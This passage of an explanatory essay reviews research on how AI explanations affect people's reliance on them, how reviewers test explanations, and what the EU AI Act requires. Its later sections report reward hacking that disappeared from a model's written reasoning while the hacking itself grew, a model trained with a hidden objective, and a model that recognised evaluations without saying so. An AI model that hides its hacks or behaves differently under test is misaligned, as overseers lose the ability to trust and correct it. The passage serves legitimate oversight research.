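This is the most direct evidence on internal coherence, but it has a serious weakness. The contradictions occurred naturally, so the researchers didn't assign them at random. They compared three questions with nine others, and those three might have been easier. A better test would give some participants a consistent explanation of the same wrong answer to the same question.

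The contradictions also gave away the right answers:

- Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million.
- It answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64 per cent for skin and 83 per cent for lungs.
- It answered that all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, then mentioned that echidnas don't.

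Anyone who noticed the contradiction could take the right answer from the second half of the text. A contradiction that doesn't point to the right answer, such as two different dates for the same event, might help less. Even with clues that did point to it, participants accepted the wrong answer about seven times in ten.

Participants agreed with wrong answers 73.2 per cent of the time when they saw no explanation, only 3.5 percentage points more often than when they saw a contradictory one. This difference could easily be due to chance. A contradiction may therefore do little more than cancel the extra reliance that an explanation creates.

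### Judging answers that people can't check

The participants in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* were high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems themselves. The problems came from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each participant saw eight, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, and earned a bonus for correctly judging whether each answer was right. Four of the answers were wrong. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which saw:

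- the answer only
- the answer and the model's chain of thought
- the answer and a summary of the chain of thought
- the answer and an argument that it was right, which another model had written afterwards
- the answer and arguments both for and against it

They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Half the answers were wrong, so this equals W / (W + R), where W is the rate at which people accept wrong answers and R is the rate at which they accept right ones. When people saw only the answer, for example, false trust was 54.2 / (54.2 + 60.4), or 47.3 per cent.

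| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers write that chains of thought and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in their own figures the answer-only group had the highest rate of false trust. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge. However, they assigned participants to groups at random, so limited knowledge should have affected every group.

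The rate at which people accept wrong answers is a clearer measure of overreliance, because accepting more right answers doesn't lower it. This rate was only 3.8 points higher with the one-sided argument than with the answer alone, and the chain of thought made no difference. With the two-sided arguments, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone. The summary had the same effect by a smaller margin, although the paper describes the two-sided arguments as the only condition with this result.

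Groups of 25 people are too small to show whether any of these differences are real. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers. If we treat those judgements as independent, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 14 points. The largest difference in the column, 11.1 points between one-sided and two-sided arguments, is smaller than that. Researchers would need about 180 people per group to have a good chance of detecting the 7.3-point advantage of two-sided arguments over the answer alone.

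The clearest effects were on right answers. People accepted these 13.6 points more often with a one-sided argument and 14.6 points more often with a chain of thought than with the answer alone. Both differences are slightly larger than the margin of error, but they are fragile, since one or two of the eight comparisons with the answer-only group might stand out by chance. The data suggest that explanations made people more willing to accept right answers, with no clear effect on wrong ones.

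Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided arguments helpful 83 per cent of the time and the chains of thought only 56.5 per cent of the time, even though the one-sided arguments came from a different model that had no part in producing the answer.

When participants found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers, and 56 per cent of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 per cent, and 67 per cent of their judgements were correct. A confusing chain of thought may have been a useful warning, because most answers that came with one were wrong. However, nobody varied how confusing the chains of thought were, and some participants may have called one unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

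### Arguments for wrong answers

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested explanations that a language model had written to make wrong answers convincing. They asked 205 people to rate their trust in 40 answers, of which 30 were wrong, and to give the main reason for each rating. Participants gave the explanation as their main reason for about 65 per cent of ratings, whether the answer was right or wrong.

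| Main reason for the rating | Trust in right answers (out of 7) | Trust in wrong answers (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| The person's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |

People who relied on the explanation trusted right and wrong answers almost equally. Those who relied on prior knowledge differed from everyone else mainly in trusting right answers more, and they trusted wrong answers nearly as much. Fan and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge makes people more sensitive to errors, which is true in the sense that those who used it distinguished between right and wrong answers.

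Before the study began, the researchers also removed the explanations that seemed least trustworthy, so the results show only that a well-made explanation can keep trust in a wrong answer close to trust in a right one. The results don't show whether people would have acted on the answers or, because every answer came with an explanation, how much trust the explanations added.

Arguments can sway people even on questions they are good at. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of answers to common-sense questions, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o argued that the bedroom, the right answer, was plausible because it is quiet and private. It also argued that the bedroom was implausible because many people share one. Participants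 saw one or both arguments. The table gives the average ratings for questions about social situations.

| Arguments shown | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |

An argument for an answer raised its rating if the answer was wrong but lowered it if the answer was right. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt it. If someone gives you reasons to think that a dropped glass might break, you may start to wonder whether it will. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different raters, so part of the drop could come from differences between the two groups.

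Every kind of argument, including two-sided arguments, narrowed the gap between right and wrong answers. On a second set of questions, about general knowledge of everyday life, two-sided arguments reduced the gap from 1.94 to 1.46. This weakens the case for two-sided arguments as a general remedy for overreliance.

This result may conflict with the exam study's because the participants differed in what they already knew. Palta's participants could judge the answers well without help, so a clever argument against a right answer could only mislead them. Most of the exam participants judged poorly without help, so arguments could do them little harm. The same pattern appears within the exam study. Among participants who said they knew the answer to a problem, 80 per cent of judgements were correct with the answer alone and 62 per cent with arguments on both sides. Among those who said they couldn't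 solve it, the figures were 47 and 57 per cent. These subgroups are even smaller than the original groups, so this explanation is an untested hypothesis. If it holds, a bank should offer two-sided arguments to a trainee but let an experienced loan officer reach her own judgement before seeing them.

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, found that the people who trusted an AI most, and were most satisfied with its explanations, did worst at answering questions with its help. They showed 136 people human and machine explanations of answers to questions about short texts. The AI was right only half the time, as in the experiments with Theta and the exam problems, so people who trusted it were bound to do badly. Had the AI been right 95 per cent of the time, the people who trusted it most might well have done best.

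Pafla and colleagues also cite a meta-review that looked for studies comparing people given AI advice and explanations with people given the advice alone. Only nine of the hundreds considered were suitable, and together they showed no significant effect of explanations on how well people classified things. Large effects could still have cancelled out, for instance if explanations led people to accept more of the AI's right answers and more of its wrong ones.

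### Bad explanations of right answers

A bad explanation can also make people reject good advice. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023), people identified birds with an AI's help, and some received deliberately wrong explanations. According to Baer and colleagues' summary, the wrong explanations made people less accurate, particularly non-experts.

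Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, had 160 people classify buildings by architectural style. Some had no help, some had the AI's advice alone, and the others had advice with either correct or incorrect explanations. Incorrect explanations of correct advice made people perform worse, both while they used the AI and when they later worked alone. Accepting the advice would have given them the right style, so the incorrect explanations must have led some people to reject it.

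Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, distinguish two ways an explanation can fail. It can be incoherent with the advice, supporting a different answer, or it can be irrelevant to the case. They tested explanations that supported the advice but were irrelevant. In one puzzle, the AI correctly advised discarding the word "flowers" from a list, but explained that the other words were colours when they were all names of flowers.

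Twenty-two students on a master's course in AI were given 19 logic puzzles, with advice on each. The advice was right for 13 of the puzzles, but six of those had misleading explanations. Students solved significantly fewer of these six than of the seven with good explanations, but weren't significantly less confident in their answers. The misleading explanations harmed the weakest students most.

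Cabitza and colleagues infer that the students hadn't noticed anything wrong with the explanations. This is hard to reconcile with the results, because a student who noticed nothing and trusted the AI would have accepted its answer and been right. It seems more likely that some students saw that the explanation made no sense and so rejected the answer, or that they followed its faulty reasoning to an answer of their own. Confidence in the final answer can't distinguish these possibilities, because someone who has just noticed the AI's mistake may also be very confident. The two sets of puzzles were also different, so the six puzzles may have been harder.

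People may also ignore a plausible explanation when they have strong opinions of their own. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants got "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but unfaithful, and they were less likely to follow the AI than those who got no explanation. Participants tended to go with their own intuition, and an explanation may have given them something specific to disagree with.

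Papenmeier and colleagues compared faithful explanations with obviously bad ones and also varied the system's accuracy. They asked people to label tweets as offensive or not, first alone and then with a classifier that was 97, 76 or 3 per cent accurate. Depending on the group, the interface highlighted the four words that had influenced the classifier most, four random words, or none. Of 327 participants, 286 gave valid data.

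| Accuracy of the classifier | Influential words | Random words | No words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The table shows the average trust people reported on a questionnaire. Accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did, and trust in the terrible classifier was low whatever the explanation. At 97 per cent accuracy, people reported less trust with either kind of highlighting than with none. At 76 per cent, only highlighting random words lowered trust. Participants at that level saw three or four mistakes in 15 tweets, and the nonsensical highlights may have confirmed a suspicion raised by those mistakes.

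People's behaviour differed from what they reported. When the 97 per cent accurate classifier was wrong and they had originally been right, they switched to its label 36 per cent of the time with influential words, 17 per cent with random words and 6 per cent with no words. These percentages are based on very little data, because the classifier was wrong so rarely that each person had at most about one chance to make this mistake. Still, they are a reason not to assume that an explanation that lowers reported trust also lowers reliance.

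### When noticing a contradiction helps

Noticing a contradiction improves reliance if contradictions are more common in explanations of wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' materials, contradictions occurred only with wrong answers, so people were right to distrust an answer when they noticed one. In the studies of birds, buildings and puzzles, the researchers attached bad explanations to right answers, so suspicion could lead people to reject them. A coherent explanation with no visible flaw tends to make people accept an answer, right or wrong, when they can't check it themselves.

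Suppose a bank's model makes 1,000 decisions and 100 are wrong. If contradictions occur at the rates in Kim's materials, 25 of the 100 wrong decisions will have letters that contradict themselves, and none of the 900 right ones will. A loan officer who notices every contradiction and overturns those decisions will correct a quarter of the errors. But 75 of the 975 coherent letters will also accompany wrong decisions. Before she reads a letter, the chance that the decision is wrong is 10 per cent. If the letter has no contradictions, the chance falls only to 7.7 per cent.

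Now suppose that 5 per cent of the letters about right decisions also contradict themselves. That adds 45 letters, so most of the 70 contradictory letters accompany right decisions. Overturning all 70 decisions would correct 25 errors but introduce 45 new ones, while checking the files would let her correct the 25 without introducing any. She should therefore treat a contradiction as a reason to check, unless she knows that contradictions rarely accompany right decisions.

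Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find contradictions and highlight them for readers. This would help people who miss them, but it might also lead readers to assume that everything else is sound.

A developer could also train the model to write explanations that don't contradict themselves. People would benefit if this made the model's answers more accurate. But if the answers stayed the same, the training would only remove a sign that an answer may be wrong. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 70 per cent of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83 per cent of the other wrong answers. If the contradictions caused that difference, removing them would lead people to accept about 13 more of every 100 wrong answers whose explanations had contained them.

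## How technical reviewers use and test explanations

A loan officer who doubts a letter can check it against the applicant's file. A technical reviewer, who might work for the bank, an auditing firm or a regulator, can also run the model on any application she likes. She can treat the letter as a hypothesis about the model and try to prove it wrong, so she doesn't have to decide whether to trust it.

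### A review step by step

Suppose the bank asks a reviewer to check Elena's letter, which says she was refused because of her two missed payments. Before running any tests, the reviewer writes down what the letter implies. Otherwise she could see a surprising result and decide that it fits the letter. "Missed payments matter" is too vague to be proved wrong, so she writes that the model would approve Elena if she had missed no payments, and would refuse someone with the same record who lived elsewhere. A colleague should make a separate list, since people often disagree about what an explanation implies.

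Next, she chooses cases that would expose the letter's explanation if it were wrong. To choose them, she needs a rival explanation, and she suspects the real reason is Elena's postcode.

| Application | If missed payments decide | If postcode decides | The model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, Elena's postcode | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Clean record, Elena's postcode | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
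| Missed payments, another postcode | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Clean record, another postcode | Approve | Approve | Approve |

If missed payments and postcode nearly always go together, most real applications fall in the first or last row and can't show which explanation is right. To find out, she needs applications from the middle rows, so she looks for real ones or creates them by editing existing files.

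The reviewer then runs the model, several times per case if its output varies, and records the exact input, the model version, her prediction and the model's decision. She records passes as well as failures, because five failures in ten checks call for a different response than five in a thousand.

A contradiction alone doesn't show what went wrong. The reviewer may have read more into the letter than it implied, or her edit may have changed something else the model uses. But in this review, both contradictions point to the postcode, so she has something specific to investigate.

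Finally, someone has to correct the explanation or the system. Rewriting the letter to mention the postcode would make it accurate but leave the penalty in place, so the bank probably needs to retrain the model. Either way, the reviewer should test the correction on new cases, because a fix designed around the four cases in the table will pass on those even if it fails on others.

Some researchers want to automate much of this work. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan at the research organisation Transluce to train an "oversight assistant" on a large collection of experiments on the model under review. The assistant would turn a reviewer's question into a criterion that an experiment can test, and then produce the data. One example question is whether a model's chain of thought contributes to its answer or rationalises an answer it had already reached. Steinhardt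 also wants people to have good grounds for trusting the results. This may be the hardest requirement to meet, because the assistant's answer would be another explanation that someone has to check.

### How much a passed check is worth

A reviewer can refute the claim that a clean record always leads to approval by finding one case where it doesn't. No number of passed tests can prove the claim, and a few provide surprisingly little evidence for it.

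Suppose that on a share p of applications, the model does something other than what the letter implies. If the reviewer draws n applications at random, the probability that the letter passes every check is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.05 and n = 20, this is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so a letter that is wrong about one application in twenty has more than a one in three chance of passing all twenty checks. To bring that chance below 0.05, she needs n greater than ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or about 58.4, so she has to run 59 checks.

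| Share of cases where the explanation fails | Chance that it passes 20 checks | Checks needed to bring the chance of a clean pass below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12 | 29 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 2,995 |

Even after 59 passes, she can't conclude that the letter is right about everyone, because a letter that fails on 1 per cent of cases would have a 55 per cent chance of passing all 59 checks.

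The same formula applies if she samples different letters and gives each a single test that would expose a bad letter. A failure rate of 5 per cent is realistic here, since between 5 and 15 per cent of the self-explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested misled all five predictors.

The formula applies only to independent checks drawn at random from the applications the bank will receive. Fifty-nine lightly edited copies of Elena's file don't meet these conditions. If the letter is right about one of them, it is probably right about most of the others.

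A reviewer who suspects the right kind of fault can find it with far fewer checks. Suppose she thinks location matters but doesn't know which postcodes the model penalises. She picks applicants with clean records from several districts, and the letter is wrong for half the people in this group. The chance that it passes all five of five such checks is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, so they are more likely to expose the fault than 59 random ones.

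But if the model penalises age, those five checks may all pass, and she learns almost nothing about age from them. She also can't use targeted checks to estimate how often the letter is wrong, because she chose them for being likely to fail. She needs some random checks for that, and to catch faults she hasn't thought of. How many are enough depends on the stakes, so Jacovi and colleagues want society or regulators to decide how much searching to require.

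### Testing the decisions themselves

Suppose the bank retrains the model, its new letters pass every check, and the model really does refuse anyone who has missed two payments. That rule may still be a bad way to choose borrowers, and no test of the letters can reveal this, because the tests compare the letters with the model's decisions, not with what borrowers later do.

The bank therefore has to measure the model's error rate separately, using cases where it knows the right answer. This is hard for refusals, because the bank sees whether people repay only if it lends to them. It could lend to 200 randomly chosen applicants whom the model would refuse. If 120 of them repaid in full, about 60 per cent of the model's refusals would be mistakes.

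The formula that gave 59 checks also works for error rates, but each check takes longer. The reviewer can test a letter just by running the model, but to test a decision she may have to wait years to find out whether the borrower repays.

### Do experts read explanations better?

The best-known studies of whether training in AI protects reviewers from being taken in by a coherent explanation did not produce encouraging results. These studies are now mostly of historical interest, because they involved attributions and small models rather than current language models.

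Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 as they used two interpretability tools, one of them SHAP, to look for common problems in machine-learning models. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and often misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared people with and without a background in AI and found that both groups had unwarranted faith in numerical explanations. People without the background tended to take the numbers as a sign of intelligence, while people with it thought they could use the numbers to analyse the system, even when they couldn't say what the numbers meant.

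In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues gave people attributions for both normal and defective image classifiers. Participants failed to identify the defective models from the attributions and relied mainly on whether the predictions looked right. In a 2022 paper, they trained models to depend on spurious cues, such as a tag on an X-ray, and tested whether three types of explanation could reveal this dependence. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know in advance which cue to look for, especially when the cue was hard to see, like a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes pointed to a spurious cue that the model wasn't using.

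This last result fits the arithmetic above. A reviewer who already suspects that a model relies on the corner marker in a chest X-ray can test this by covering the marker, with or without a heatmap. The methods did worst when reviewers had no such suspicion, which is when they most need an explanation.

Human auditors did better in a more recent study. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim of doing whatever it believed the systems that score AI responses would rate highly, including exploiting those systems' errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim or how it had been trained. Three found the aim, using methods that included searching the training data, provoking revealing behaviour and examining the model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders.

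The fourth team failed, but it could only send the model questions, while the other three also had its internal settings and training data. Because the study had only four teams and one model, it can't show how much of the difference was due to access. It does suggest that skilled reviewers can uncover something a model doesn't disclose if they have several independent ways to look. An outside auditor who sees only the model's answers and its explanations of them is in a much weaker position.

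### When training changes what a model writes

Reviewers of language models often read the chain of thought to look for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. A coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. If the model writes "I'll just return what the test expects" in its chain of thought, a reviewer can catch the hack.

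Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally penalised the model's written reasoning for such shortcuts. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning during training. But signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

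As a rough calculation, if there were 100 hacks at the start of training, the model would mention about 89 of them. If hacks then increased in line with the signs in the solutions, there would be 126 by the end, and the model would mention 80. The number it left out would have quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. A reviewer who tracked the model's vocabulary would have seen a fall of 61 per cent and might have concluded that the problem was going away.

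In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the figures don't describe the Gemini models that people use. Still, the model's reasoning was never a complete record, since it left out one hack in nine even at the start.

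Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Any developer who trains a model until reviewers stop finding problems in its reasoning runs the same risk that the reasoning will become more consistent with good behaviour while the behaviour gets worse.

Reviewers may also not know how far a model can control what it writes. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control their chains of thought. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

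### Translating internal activity into text

Models may also leave things out of their written reasoning because they no longer need to write them down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning, and that OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is concerned that reading outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as this trend continues, so it is prioritising the development of monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

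One such tool translates a language model's internal activity into ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built it from two copies of the model and describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The first copy receives an activation, a long list of numbers representing the model's internal state at one point, and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. The researchers train both copies together to make the reconstruction as close to the original as possible.

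Suppose the model has inferred that the user is a nurse. If the description leaves this out, the second copy will probably reconstruct the part of the activation that represents the user's occupation less accurately, so training encourages the first copy to include it. But nothing in the training explicitly rewards descriptions for being readable or faithful. In principle, the two copies could end up using phrases that carry the right information between them but mean something different to a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative over training in all three models they evaluated. This makes the tool useful but doesn't guarantee that any one description is true.

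They used it in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, 59 passes in random checks sample only its behaviour in tests, and its failure rate in ordinary use could be higher.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated the descriptions as leads and corroborated them by independent methods, such as varying the prompt and applying other interpretability techniques. The reviewer used the same procedure on Elena's letter. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. It is unclear whether human reviewers would benefit as much, since a fluent description may persuade people more easily, but people may also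 be better at spotting an odd one.

Lindsey is similarly cautious. Complete explanations of how a network works have been difficult to produce, while translation into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it in production. But the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act gives some of these tasks a legal basis. Three of its articles concern explanations and the people who oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. In the table, the "provider" is the company that develops the system, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it, such as Elena's bank.

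| Article | Who benefits | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The deployer | The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must come with instructions that include the level of accuracy the provider has tested. |
| 14 | The people who oversee the system | They must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. |
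| 86 | The person affected by a decision | The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. |

None of the three articles mentions coherence or faithfulness. Article 13 requires the instructions to be "correct", but this applies to the manual that comes with the system, not to the letters it produces. The article also requires providers to describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable".

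Article 86 comes closest to requiring faithfulness. If Elena's letter cited missed payments but the model had used her postcode, the bank would have misdescribed a main element of the decision, so she would have a good argument that the explanation wasn't meaningful. The consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) supports this reading. It insists that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, and Elena can't challenge a postcode penalty that her letter doesn't mention. A self-contradictory letter presumably wouldn't be "clear". But Article 86 specifies no test for either quality, and a bank might argue that a plausible, readable letter is enough.

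Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. It also mentions tools that help overseers interpret the output. These two aims can conflict, since explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Telling a loan officer about automation bias might satisfy the wording, but testing whether she catches wrong decisions would reveal much more about whether she relies on the system too heavily.

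The Act also treats oversight and accuracy as separate requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that oversight is meant particularly for risks that persist despite the other requirements, which include accuracy and robustness. A provider therefore can't rely on good explanations instead of measuring the error rate.

Most of these duties don't apply yet because amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed Articles 13 and 14 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). These articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

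The status of Article 86 is less clear. The amendments don't postpone it, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed, so people may not be able to use the right in practice until December 2027. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so Elena may have to rely on the Consumer Credit Directive instead.
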